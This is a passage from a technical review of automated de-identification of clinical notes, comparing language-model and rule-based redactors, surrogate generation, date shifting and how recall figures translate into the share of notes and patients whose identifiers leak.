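A language model can review the removals and reverse the needless ones, but giving it a veto weakens the protection of a union, in which an identifier stays in the note only if every detector misses it. A single wrong judgement by the reviewer can then put an identifier back. When Burkin let the language model review everything the tagger had found, precision rose by 18.7 points, but the model rejected the names of real hospitals and wards. Barring it from judging places and organisations reduced the loss to two identifiers and still raised precision by 11.9 points.

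When the model also reviewed its own findings, recall fell by 24.6 points, to 71.1%, and precision rose by only 3.3 points. Burkin concludes that a model judges its own findings poorly. The experiment doesn't show why, but it does show that asking the same model a second question can't replace using a second detector.

### Failing closed and checking the output

If a detector crashes, it returns no identifiers, and poorly designed software may treat the note as if it contained none. Software that fails closed, as DeidSharp does, releases nothing when an error occurs.

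*Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a redactor for Greek hospital documents that checks for errors nobody would otherwise notice. Each time it starts, the redactor processes a fixed test note and compares the result with the expected one. If an update has changed the redactor's output for that note, it holds every document for review.

Failing closed delays some notes, and it doesn't help when the model runs normally but misses a name. DeidSharp therefore has a final check called a leak guard. The hospital's database already holds the patient's name, date of birth and record number, so simple code can search the finished text for those values and block its release if any remain. This should work well for "Ruth Adeyemi" and "4471903". It would catch "Tobias" only if the database lists her brother, and it would not catch her occupation. Burkin had no database records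 to go with the test notes, so neither the leak guard nor the detector that uses the same records has been tested.

Rorris and colleagues tested a different kind of final check, a guard that flags text shaped like an identifier, such as a phone number or postcode, unless Morpheus inserted it as a surrogate. On 500 synthetic discharge notes, Morpheus left 271 identifiers wholly or partly in place, and the guard flagged two of them.

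Most of the 271 were names and addresses of hospitals, which have no fixed format and which the guard was not designed to find. Only seven belonged to types it looks for, and it missed five of those. Two were postcodes without the label or town name that its rule required. The other three were street names under a label missing from a rule that the guard shared with the main redactor, so both missed them. A final check helps most when it uses information the redactor didn't have, and a patient database would be a better source of that than another set of patterns.

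### Making surrogates

Once the software has found the identifiers, it has to replace them with fake values, called surrogates. *TIDE 2.0* computes each surrogate from the original value and a secret key. For each word of a name, a mathematical function scrambles the word and the key into a large number, which the software uses to pick from a list of 2,276 surrogates. The same name gets the same surrogate in every note, so researchers can follow a patient over time, and the hospital doesn't have to store a table of real and fake names. Changing the key changes all the surrogates. HIPAA's restriction on codes derived from patients' details may apply to these surrogates.

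Record numbers need a different method because other software may expect them to have a certain length. *TIDE 2.0* uses a method called FF3 to encrypt an eight-digit number into another eight-digit number. Researchers have shown how to attack FF3 when the numbers are short, and NIST has dropped it from its current draft standard.

Two real values can end up with the same surrogate, which is called a collision. Posada and colleagues measured how often this happens with made-up values:

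| Original values | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 eight-digit numbers | 0% |
| All three- to five-digit numbers | 34.8–36.6% |
| 2,000 names | 0.4% |
| 20,000 names | 3.3% |

Eight-digit numbers can't collide, because the encryption turns each one into a different number. Shorter numbers are too easy to attack, so the software pads them to six digits, encrypts them and cuts the results back to the original length. That cut can make different numbers identical. If the collision rate is defined the same way as for names, 1,000 different short numbers would become only about 640.

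Single names should also collide more often than these figures suggest. If the function spreads names evenly over 2,276 entries, any group of 57 different first names has about an even chance of containing two with the same surrogate. A collision makes two people look like one, though it reveals neither original name. If notes mention nurses by first name only, a study's count of patients per nurse could be wrong.

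The opposite error splits one person in two. The scrambling function treats "Adeyemi" and the typo "Adeyemy" as unrelated, and does the same with "Ruth" and "R." *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows a note in which another system turned "Jon Smith" and "J Smith", the same doctor, into "Morgan Blake" and "B Cooper". The paper's own system first uses record numbers, similar names and other details to work out which mentions refer to the same person. This raised the paper's measure of consistency between people from 62.1% to 92.5%.

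Surrogates also make needless removals harder to notice. Readers can see that something is missing from "[NAME] palsy", but they may mistake "Marsh's palsy" for a real disease. Morpheus altered 190 of the 6,747 clinical terms that Rorris and colleagues had marked to keep, and three-quarters of the altered terms were drug names or conditions named after people.

### Shifting dates

Researchers often need to know how long a patient waited or stayed, so *TIDE 2.0* moves dates instead of removing them. It uses the key and the patient's identity to compute one offset of 3 to 180 days, forwards or backwards, and applies it to every date in that patient's record. If Ruth Adeyemi's offset is ten days forwards, her visit on 14 March becomes 24 March, and her follow-up on 28 March becomes 7 April, which is still two weeks after the visit.

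Replacing a date can make it inconsistent with the rest of the text. If "Tuesday 14 March" becomes "Tuesday 24 March", the weekday is wrong, because the 24th is a Friday. Das and colleagues describe a system that changed a patient's year of birth from 1973 to 1980 but left a mention of a 50th birthday in a note from 2023. Their own system adds checks for weekdays, ages and the order of events, and it raised their measure of consistency over time from 46% to 91.9%.

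A missed date can reveal a patient's real dates as well as make the released text contradict itself. Suppose the note also contained "review in one week, 21 March" and the model missed that date. The released text would put the visit on 24 March and the review a week later on 21 March. A reader who noticed could work out that the visit was actually on 14 March, and recover all the other dates in her record by moving them back ten days.

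## How many identifiers do current redactors miss?

In tests published since 2025, the better local redactors missed roughly 1% to 5% of identifiers in the kind of hospital notes they were developed for. Miss rates can be much higher on other text. A small model from Stanford missed 12% of identifiers in Stanford's own notes and 23% in another institution's. Studies count misses differently, so it is safest to compare redactors within the same study.

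### What people miss

Human reviewers overlook identifiers too. In 2008, Neamatullah and colleagues published a rule-based redactor called deid. They found that one person reading nursing notes caught 81% of the identifiers on average, and two people together caught 94%. Deid caught 97% in the notes used to develop it, a result Burkin later reproduced exactly. Kuo and colleagues report that it caught 94% in a separate set of notes.

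In Oxford, one clinician found 98.6% of the identifying words that a more senior colleague had marked in radiology and pathology reports. They disagreed only where one of them had overlooked a word. The figure may be slightly too high, since it leaves out any word that both overlooked. Microsoft's hosted service, with its recall of 95%, missed more than three times as large a share as the clinician did.

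Reading notes by hand is slow, though. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 87 seconds per note. At that pace, one person would need about twelve working years to read a million notes.

Researchers often compare redactors on i2b2 2014, a shared collection of 1,304 notes with realistic fake identifiers, and some scores on it are close to perfect. According to Rorris and colleagues, the developers of the rule-based redactor Philter reported that it found 99.9% of the identifying words in the i2b2 test set. In Burkin's test on different notes, Philter found 91.5% of the identifiers, and 93% of the passages it removed were harmless. The two tests count differently, but that can hardly explain so many needless removals.

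### Six redactors on the same notes

Burkin ran DeidSharp and five other free tools on 1,307 intensive care nursing notes and 494 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The notes contained 889 identifiers and the summaries contained 29,023. The recall-first version of DeidSharp combines a language model with a clinical tagger, while the precision-first version leaves out the tagger. Stanford/Penn is a token classifier built for medical reports, and GLiNER is a general model that looks for whatever types of identifier the user names.

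| Redactor | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, recall-first | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp, precision-first | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| deid | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
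| GLiNER | 76.8% | 11.1% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

In the nursing notes, DeidSharp's recall-first version missed 10 identifiers and Stanford/Penn missed 35, a difference too large to put down to chance. The comparison with deid, which missed 24, is less clear because the 95% interval for DeidSharp's lead runs from zero to 3.3 percentage points. deid had a big advantage because its developers built it on these notes, and its default settings include lists of names and places taken from them. Still, a rule-based program from 2008, fitted to one hospital, came close to a 26-billion-parameter language model.

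DeidSharp had a smaller advantage of its own. An AI assistant wrote the examples in DeidSharp's prompt from fictional versions of the misses in the other half of the same collection, while the five rival tools were not adjusted to these notes.

The discharge summaries need more caution because Burkin had to invent their identifiers. The hospital's data team had replaced every identifier with a blank before sharing the summaries. Where the surrounding words showed what was missing, as in "Dr. ___", a rule chose the type of replacement. No rule applied to 12,632 blanks. Burkin checked a sample of 100 of these, found that all 100 stood for names, and filled the 12,632 blanks with first names or surnames.

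Nearly all the misses are among those 12,632 names. Stanford/Penn found 99.3% of the other identifiers but only 40.7% of these names. The recall-first version of DeidSharp found 99.96% of the others and 89.2% of these names, which account for about 1,364 of its 1,371 misses. Real notes also contain names without a title or label, so this result is a useful warning. But an invented name may fit its sentence badly, and each summary uses one invented patient throughout. That repetition suits DeidSharp, which removes a name everywhere once the language model has listed it. Its 21-point lead over Stanford/Penn could be much smaller on real names.

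Philter's 99.4% also overstates how much it removed, because Burkin's lenient headline measure counts partly removed identifiers as fully removed. Philter removed 83% of the identifying characters, compared with 97% for the recall-first version.

Burkin's third test used 1,051 clinical search queries written by a language model. GLiNER found 99.2% of the identifiers in these queries but 76.8% of those in the nursing notes, so testing on synthetic text can make a redactor seem much better than it is.

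### Why Privacy Filter found only a third

OpenAI reports a headline F1 score of 96% for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large multilingual collection of synthetic text. F1 and recall are different measures, but that difference can't explain the gap between an F1 of 96% and a recall of 33%.

A better explanation is that Privacy Filter looks for fewer kinds of identifiers. de Bourcy and colleagues define a private date as a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person, and a private address as a location associated with such a person. They say the model is designed to keep context that often isn't strongly linked to a person. For the synthetic benchmark, they also left out categories that had no counterpart among the model's labels. Burkin followed HIPAA's list, which counts the date of a hospital visit as an identifier. Privacy Filter could therefore leave "14 March"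 in Ruth Adeyemi's note, as its own definition allows, and Burkin would count the date as missed.

Privacy Filter's narrower definition of an identifier could account for at most about four-fifths of its misses on the discharge summaries. This is a rough limit, because Burkin doesn't split the misses by category. The summaries contain 12,632 invented names and 16,391 other identifiers, and the model missed 20,664 in total. Even if it missed all 16,391 of the others, it must also have missed at least 4,273 of the invented names, or about a third of them. The real share is probably lower than four-fifths, because the 16,391 also include some names, such as those after "Dr.". It could be higher if the model leaves clinicians' names in place because they are not private persons.

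Two other causes probably contribute. Nurses write tersely, and Privacy Filter does badly on dates and phone numbers without explanatory words nearby. Burkin also used the default operating point, and a setting that favours recall would have found more identifiers. Privacy Filter is a poor choice for clinical notes unless a hospital fine-tunes it to match local policy, as de Bourcy and colleagues recommend.

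### Results in French, German and Greek

In Bordeaux, Dorémus and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B removed 96.3% of the 1,919 identifiers in nurses' emergency notes, at a precision of 97.2%. It removed every identifier from 93.3% of the notes that contained any. After the same training, Llama 2 7B did so for only 69% of those notes, and Mixtral 8×7B, the largest of the three models, for only 64%.

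The model missed names in four Bordeaux notes, one belonging to a patient and three to doctors. The paper's abstract gives recall for names as 99.15%, but its error analysis gives 99.8%, with no explanation of the difference. The lower figure could be a count of notes, if about 470 of them contained a name. The higher figure could come from either four misses out of all 1,919 identifiers, which is the wrong total for names, or one missed patient name out of the 555 names of patients and staff. Four misses out of 555 names would give 99.3%. The model rarely misses a name on any of these counts, but its recall for places was only 86.1%.

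For German, the best-known result comes from the LLM-Anonymizer, which Wiest and colleagues published in 2025. According to Rorris and colleagues' summary, a compressed version of Llama-3 70B removed 99.2% of the identifying characters in 250 clinical letters. The test covered only the patient's name, date of birth, record number and address, not clinicians' names, dates of care or hospital names.

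Rorris and colleagues' own results for Greek show that those exclusions matter a great deal. Their redactor, Morpheus, removed 96.6% of the 7,937 identifiers in 500 discharge notes. Dates of care and details of the hospital made up 254 of its 271 misses. Morpheus caught every date of birth and 774 of the 775 names of patients and relatives, but only 73% of hospital names.

Each note had about 16 identifiers, so even a miss rate of 3.4% left some identifying text in 210 of the 500 notes. Most of that text was harmless to the patient on its own. Three notes kept a complete detail linked to a patient, which was a relative's phone number in two notes and a companion's surname in the third. The notes were synthetic, with fixed layouts, and Rorris and colleagues warn that real notes may be harder to redact.

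### Places, hospitals and local numbers

Posada and colleagues give the fullest breakdown by type of identifier. *SHIELD* provides the first three columns of results below, which are for Stanford notes. *TIDE 2.0* provides the last column, which shows how Stanford's small model performed on the i2b2 2014 notes from a different institution. All figures are recall.

| Identifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash (hosted) | GPT-OSS 120B (downloadable) | Small model, Stanford notes | Small model, other institution |
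|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Doctors' names | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Patients' names | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Record numbers and other IDs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Phone numbers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Hospital names | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Locations | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Locations are the weakest category for all three models at Stanford, partly because *SHIELD* treats a whole address as one identifier and counts it as found only if the model covers at least 80% of it. The small model's recall for locations rises from 0.55 to 0.87 when measured by word fragments instead. It often removed most of an address but left a piece behind. A leftover postcode can still narrow down where a patient lives, though a stray house number does little harm.

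Hospital names are hard to redact almost everywhere. In Bordeaux, 31 of the 63 notes that the model failed to clean still named a health or social care facility. Missing the name of a large hospital is less serious than missing a surname, because the hospital has many thousands of patients, but the name of a specialist clinic with a few dozen patients could help identify one of them.

Phone and record numbers are harder to detect than they look because their formats vary from place to place. In Oxford, the redactor AnonCAT found 53% of medical record numbers before Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned it, and 91% afterwards.

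Most names in clinical notes belong to staff, so the studies show less than they appear to about how well redactors find patients' names. Of 6,901 identifying name words in the Oxford reports, only 31 referred to patients. Microsoft's 97.6% recall for names therefore measures almost entirely how well it finds the names of doctors and nurses. Stanford's collection has 1,031 patient names, enough for a meaningful estimate, and the small model did slightly worse on them than on doctors' names.

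### What happens at a second hospital

When Stanford's small model was run on the i2b2 notes, its overall recall fell from 0.88 to 0.77, so its miss rate nearly doubled. Hospital names, record numbers and phone numbers account for 56% of the fall, and dates for another 33%. The model still found most of the dates, but they are so common in the i2b2 notes that a modest drop in date recall noticeably lowered overall recall.

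Precision fell only from 0.89 to 0.87, which could mislead a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere. Needless removals are easy to spot in the output, so staff who saw no more of them than usual might assume that the model was working as well as it did at Stanford. They would discover the extra misses only by comparing the output with notes in which people had marked the identifiers.

Some of the fall is because the two institutions marked identifiers differently. When categories are ignored, the model covered 99% of identifying characters at Stanford and 95% in the i2b2 notes. This fall is smaller, but the share of identifying text left untouched still rose from 1% to 5%.

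Zambare and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned BERT, a much older and smaller language model, on American discharge summaries and tested it on Canadian referral letters. Its recall was 0.98, compared with 0.99 on summaries like those it was trained on. But the same program had generated the fake identifiers in both sets of documents, so the style of the notes changed between the two tests while the names, phone numbers and record numbers kept the same formats. Stanford's model was tested on changes in both. Together, the two studies suggest that unfamiliar identifiers lead to more missed identifiers than unfamiliar prose does, though neither tested this directly.

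Larger models were not reliably better at moving from the Canadian letters to the American summaries. After training on the letters, Qwen-7B found 64% of the identifiers in the summaries, and Llama-8B found 85%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, given only instructions and an example, found 97%, but 30% of what it removed was harmless.

Even within one hospital, the share of identifiers a model finds can vary with the type of document. In *SHIELD*, a Stanford model that specialises in radiology reports found nearly every phone number in those reports but only 81% of the phone numbers in Stanford's mixed notes. Posada and colleagues suggest sending each type of note to a model that suits it.

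### Whose identifiers get missed

An average miss rate can hide a much higher rate for some patients. To test for this, Zambare and colleagues fine-tuned several models on notes with American identifiers, then swapped in names, addresses and phone numbers typical of speakers of other languages, keeping the notes in English. The table shows recall for three of those models, for a large model that received only a prompt, and for obi-deid-bert, a clinical redactor that anyone can download.

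| Model | American | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Llama-8B | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama-70B (prompt only) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| obi-deid-bert | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

BERT missed 1% of American identifiers and 25% of Bengali ones. A hospital that tested it mainly on patients with American names would report excellent results while exposing a minority of its patients far more often. Llama-70B missed identifiers at nearly the same rate across the languages, but a quarter of its removals from the American notes were unnecessary, and it processed only ten words a second.

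The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from names. A patient with a Bengali name who lives in Chicago has an American address and phone number, so the gap for such a patient could be smaller than the table suggests. The program that generated the identifiers also has only a few to draw from in some languages.

The problem seems fairly easy to reduce. When Zambare and colleagues trained BERT and two related models on identifiers from several languages, recall was at least 95%, even for a language left out of the training. Most results were above 97%. The same program supplied the identifiers for training and testing, so recall might be lower on real names.

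Zambare and colleagues found no disparity between masculine and feminine names, with differences in recall generally below 0.05. That threshold is quite loose, because a redactor that finds 96% of men's names and 92% of women's would meet it while missing women's names twice as often. They cite Xiao and colleagues (2023), who found significant disparities by gender and race in most of the redactors they examined.

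### What needless removals destroy

The recall-first version of DeidSharp removed little text needlessly from the nursing notes, even though its precision was only 54%, because the notes contain few identifiers. By a rough calculation, it made one needless removal for every two notes, and it removed 0.57% of the text that should have stayed. The precision-first version removed 0.15% of that text. Philter removed 7.8%, with about nine needless removals per note.

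The amount of text lost doesn't show whether any of it was important. In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada and colleagues cite a physician review in which most needless removals changed the clinical meaning of the note. Zambare and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each sentence had lost clinical information. About 1% of sentences had done so with most redactors, compared with 11% with Presidio, Microsoft's free toolkit. These findings are compatible because needless removals affect few sentences but often take out something a doctor would want to know.

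The losses also cluster in certain kinds of words. Morpheus preserved 99.9% of the diagnoses that Rorris and colleagues checked, but it altered about 6% of drug names and 20% of medical terms named after people. A count of patients on a particular drug could be wrong by far more than the overall loss of 2.8%.

Some small general models added text, which is worse than deleting words. In Oxford, Gemma-7B invented medical history and treatment advice, and only 2% of the words it removed were identifying. Two other small models padded their output with explanations or strings of punctuation until they were given ten worked examples. All three models date from 2024, and newer small models do much better.

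The effect of these losses depends on how the text is used. Posada and colleagues cite one study in which language models trained on automatically redacted notes performed almost as well as models trained on the originals. Scattered errors can have little effect on such training because it draws on patterns across many notes. But a researcher looking for the twelve patients who had a rare reaction to a drug could miss one if the drug's name is removed from that patient's note.

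## Why do published miss rates disagree, and which measure matters?

Published miss rates disagree partly because researchers score the same output in different ways, and partly because their gold standards leave out different identifiers. To find out how many patients a release would expose, a hospital has to count the notes and patients with at least one revealing identifier left, because even an accurate miss rate doesn't measure this. The share of notes and patients affected can be large even when recall is 99%.

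### One output, several recall figures

Posada and colleagues scored *TIDE 2.0* on the i2b2 2014 notes in several ways:

| Scoring rule | Recall |
|---|---|
| Right category, at least 80% overlap, identifier boundaries as i2b2 marked them | 0.69 |
| Right category, at least 80% overlap, boundaries adjusted to Stanford's conventions | 0.77 |
| Right category, at least 50% overlap, adjusted boundaries | 0.82 |
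| Share of identifying characters covered, any category | 0.95 |

Overlap here means the text that the model's span and the gold standard's span share, divided by all the text that either covers. A span can therefore fail by being too long. If the gold standard marks "67" and the model marks "67 years old", the overlap is 2 characters out of 12, so the age counts as missed even though the software removed all of it.

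The gap between 0.69 and 0.77 comes from differences in annotation. The i2b2 annotators marked only the number in an age and marked each part of an address separately, while Stanford's annotators included the unit and marked whole addresses. Posada and colleagues changed the i2b2 annotations to match Stanford's, extending 1,390 ages and merging neighbouring address parts 950 times. The redactor's output didn't change, so the lower figure doesn't mean that more text leaked.

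The rise to 0.82 is harder to interpret because a 50% threshold accepts more spans that are harmlessly long, but also accepts spans that leave part of an identifier unredacted.

The 0.95 figure is closest to what a reader of the released notes would see, because the software replaces whatever the model marks, even under the wrong label. But the 5% left in the text could be stray house numbers or complete surnames. The measure also gives more weight to long identifiers, so a forty-character address counts as much as ten mentions of "Ruth".

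*Your Most Valuable Data is Trapped in Text* (El Emam and Hou) compares scoring rules on two small errors. In one, the software removes "Dr. Ana Lee" where the gold standard marks only "Ana Lee". In the other, it removes "Alicinia" from "Alicinia Chen" and leaves the surname. The last row of this table adds the 80% rule from *TIDE 2.0*, applied without regard to category.

| Rule | Removed "Dr." as well | Left "Chen" behind |
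|---|---|---|
| Characters covered | 7 of 7 | 8 of 13 |
| At least 50% overlap | Found | Found |
| Exact boundaries | Missed | Missed |
| Whole identifier covered | Found | Missed |
| At least 80% overlap | Missed | Missed |

Of the yes-or-no rules, only "whole identifier covered" distinguishes the harmless error from the leaked surname. Heider and Meystre (2024) used it to score names for that reason in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing*. They found that the rule-based redactor deid located names reliably but often marked too little of them. It therefore did much worse under this rule than under one that accepts any overlap, such as Burkin's headline measure.

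Heider and Meystre also point out that most earlier studies don't explain how they counted matches. A reader who sees "95% recall" in such a study can't tell whether the other 5% leaked or whether the 95% includes names with the surname still showing.

### Identifiers missing from the gold standard

No scoring rule can count a miss if the annotators also overlooked the identifier. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports many such identifiers at Texas Children's Hospital.

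The study used 100 notes about 96 patients from the hospital's cancer service. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers and discussed doubtful cases with an oncologist and regulatory staff. The annotators didn't mark the notes independently, so the study has no measure of how often they would have disagreed. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers, so overall recall mostly reflects how well a redactor finds dates.

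The team tested eight language models through a hosted service. Only one, GPT-oss-20B, is small enough to run on a workstation, and it ran out of output space on some notes. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence about small local models, but a faulty gold standard would distort a test of any redactor.

Many of the difficult identifiers were local, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, "Mark Wallace Tower" and staff pager numbers. A model instructed to look for HIPAA's 18 categories may mistake "TCH" for a medical abbreviation. With such instructions, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed 211 of the marked identifiers. Of those, 61 were local: 38 institution abbreviations, 15 building or facility names, and 8 department or clinic codes.

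Palacios and colleagues then added four types of local identifier to the prompt: institution names and abbreviations, building names, pager numbers, and staff names next to credentials. The model now caught 48 of the 61, but it also removed more harmless text, such as clock times and laboratory values. A further version of the prompt added examples of text to keep, which restored some of the lost precision.

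The models also removed 414 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked, which ordinary scoring treats as needless removals. To check, the team took the ten notes where the models and the gold standard disagreed most, and a domain expert reviewed 49 of the removals in context. All 49 were true identifiers. They came from 22 different terms, and marking those terms everywhere in the ten notes raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758.

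The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's results, averaged over five runs.

| Prompt | Recall, 100 notes, original marks | Precision, 100 notes, original marks | Recall, 10 notes, corrected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA categories only | 95.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| Plus local identifiers | 97.5% | 80.7% | 98.0% |
| Plus local identifiers and text to keep | 96.9% | 82.9% | 98.1% |

The HIPAA-only prompt had the best balance of recall and precision on the original marks, but by far the worst recall on the corrected ones. The choice of notes doesn't explain the drop, because the same prompt scored 97.2% on the same ten notes with the original marks.

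A short calculation shows what happened. If the gold standard contains a share *g* of the true identifiers, then:

true recall = *g* × (recall on marked identifiers) + (1 − *g*) × (recall on unmarked identifiers)

In the ten notes, *g* was 1,531 out of 1,758, or 0.871. Multiplying 0.871 by 0.972 gives 0.847, which accounts for all of the corrected recall. With the HIPAA-only prompt, the model must therefore have found almost none of the 227 added identifiers. The annotators had missed these too, so the original test made the model look far safer than it was. A small model trained on notes that those annotators had marked would probably learn to miss the same kinds of identifiers.

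Palacios and colleagues acknowledge the biases in this correction. They picked the ten notes because of the disagreement, so the 13% of identifiers missing there is not an estimate for the other ninety. The expert considered only terms that a model had flagged, which favours those models and leaves out identifiers that people and models both missed. The added prompt instructions came from studying errors in these same notes, so they may recover fewer identifiers in new notes. The 49 confirmations don't settle the status of the other 365 removals because they cover few terms, all from unusual notes.

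Whether "TCH" should count is also debatable. Palacios and colleagues argue that it falls under HIPAA's catch-all category, and that a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child. But if researchers already know that every note comes from Texas Children's, they learn nothing new from the abbreviation alone. Every gold standard reflects a policy on questions like this, so a hospital with a narrower policy could report higher recall for the same software.

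The choice of notes can affect the miss rate just as much. Stanford's older redactor, TiDE, found 75.9% of the identifiers in the cancer notes but 97.6% in 49 neurology notes from the same hospital. The neurology notes contained few local identifiers, and the people who compiled them had prepared them for use with TiDE.

### From recall to leaking notes

Suppose a hospital releases *N* notes with an average of *k* identifiers each, and its redactor has recall *r*. The expected number of missed identifiers is:

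*N* × *k* × (1 − *r*)

Stanford's test notes average 7.4 identifiers each, and the i2b2 notes average 20.9. At a recall of 0.99, a thousand Stanford notes would contain about 74 missed identifiers, and a thousand i2b2 notes about 209.

If the redactor finds each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *k* identifiers in a note with probability *r*<sup>*k*</sup>. When *r* is 0.99 and a note has 7.4 identifiers, that probability is 0.99<sup>7.4</sup>, or 0.93, so about 7% of notes leak at least one identifier. With 20.9 identifiers, about 19% do.

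In practice, misses tend to cluster within notes. Posada and colleagues point out that a hospital abbreviation the model can't recognize tends to appear several times in the same note. A generative model that stops early can also leave every later identifier unredacted. Clustering puts the same expected number of misses into fewer notes. If the 209 misses came in groups of four, only about 52 of the thousand notes would leak, instead of the 190 expected if misses were independent. Differences in note length have a similar effect, because a long note with many misses still counts as one leaking note.

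The formula therefore tends to overstate the share of leaking notes. The table compares its predictions with three published tests, using *k* and *r* calculated from each test's totals.

| Test | Identifiers per note | Recall | Leaking notes, predicted | Leaking notes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux emergency notes that contained identifiers, Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 96.3% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Synthetic Greek discharge notes, Morpheus | 15.9 | 96.6% | 42% | 42% |
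| Texas cancer notes, DeepSeek V3.2 | 53 | 98.3% | 60% | about 40% |

The prediction is almost exact for the Greek notes, possibly because their fixed layouts gave each note a similar number of identifiers. It is least accurate for the Texas notes, which ranged from 91 to 32,767 characters.

DeepSeek had the highest recall in the table, but it left identifiers in about six times the share of notes that the Bordeaux model did, because the Texas notes contained far more identifiers. None of the eight models tested in Texas fully cleaned more than 65% of the notes. Comparing redactors by recall alone would hide how many notes still contain identifiers.

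A hospital that doesn't want to assume independence can use a simpler upper limit. Every leaking note contains at least one miss, so the share of leaking notes can't exceed the average number of misses per note, *k* × (1 − *r*). At a recall of 0.99, that limit is 7.4% for Stanford's average and 20.9% for i2b2's, only slightly above the estimates from the formula. The limit is useless when notes average one miss or more. DeepSeek came close to that in Texas, averaging about 0.9 misses per note.

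### All-or-nothing recall

Counting leaking documents directly is better than estimating their number. *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) does this with all-or-nothing recall, which is the share of documents containing a given type of identifier in which the redactor removed every instance of that type. A document with ten mentions of a patient's surname scores zero if one mention remains.

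They give the example of 100 documents that mention patients' surnames 250 times. A redactor that finds 230 of the mentions has an ordinary recall of 0.92. If the 20 missed mentions are in 20 different documents, its all-or-nothing recall is 0.80, and 20 patients' surnames are exposed.

The gap can be much wider on real output. Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based redactor on the 2006 i2b2 collection and counted direct identifiers, such as names and record numbers, which can identify a person on their own. The redactor found four-fifths of them (an ordinary recall of 0.80) but left at least one in most of the documents (an all-or-nothing recall of 0.19).

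El Emam and Hou use the same term for a slightly different measure, which scores each distinct value in a document. If "Ana Liu" appears three times and the redactor finds only two, that name scores zero, but other names in the document can still score one. The measure shows which values leaked, but a document with one exposed name out of five would still score 0.80. Anyone comparing two all-or-nothing figures has to check which unit each uses.

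Neither version covers patients with several notes. Scaiano and colleagues assume one document per patient, but a hospital's release may include dozens for each. All-or-nothing recall by patient would be the share of patients with no identifier missed in any note. A patient with ten notes of 7.4 identifiers each has 74 identifiers in total. If misses are independent and recall is 0.99, the probability of catching all 74 is 0.99<sup>74</sup>, or 48%, so about half of such patients would have at least one identifier left in their notes.

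The true share is probably lower, because the same names and dates recur across a patient's notes. A redactor that can't recognise one patient's surname may miss it in all ten notes, yet catch another patient's name every time. The misses then fall repeatedly on fewer patients. Burkin allowed for this dependence by keeping each patient's notes together when calculating uncertainty, but did not report all-or-nothing recall.

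### Weighting misses by severity

All-or-nothing recall can be too harsh if it covers every category. In the Greek test, only three of the 210 leaking notes kept a complete detail linked to a patient. Heider and Meystre rank patients' names as more revealing than clinicians' names, which they rank above hospital names. Ford and colleagues add that part of a name or a date of birth is usually not enough on its own to identify someone.

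Scaiano and colleagues build this difference into their calculation by treating one leaked direct identifier as enough to identify the patient, but requiring at least two leaked quasi-identifiers. For direct identifiers, let *w* be the share of documents that contain a given type, and *r* the all-or-nothing recall for that type. The probability that a document leaks at least one direct identifier is:

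1 − (1 − *w*₁(1 − *r*₁)) × (1 − *w*₂(1 − *r*₂)) × …

Suppose a redactor has an all-or-nothing recall of 0.98 for patients' names, which appear in every note, and 0.90 for phone numbers, which appear in a fifth of the notes. Each type then leaks in 2% of notes, and about 4% of notes leak at least one of the two. The redactor is much worse at catching phone numbers, but they add no more risk than names because they appear in fewer notes.

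For quasi-identifiers, *r* is ordinary recall. A value that appears *m* times leaks at least once with probability *q* = 1 − *r*<sup>*m*</sup>. If a document has *n* different values, the probability that two or more leak is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *nq*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

If misses are independent and recall is 0.95, a document with five quasi-identifiers that each appear twice has about an 8% chance of leaking two or more of them. The same formula predicted that 47% of documents in the 2006 i2b2 notes would leak two or more quasi-identifiers, but 37% did.

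The two-leak rule is only a rough guide. It classes a leaked "James" as identifying the patient, though thousands of people share the name, but treats "state poet laureate" by itself as harmless even though it identifies one person. Someone has to read the misses to find cases like these.

With separate figures for each category, a hospital can see when a redactor gets worse at finding patients' names, even if it gets better at finding dates. The hospital could instead multiply the expected number of misses in each category by a weight and add up the results, but this total could improve even though the redactor missed more names. There are also no agreed weights.

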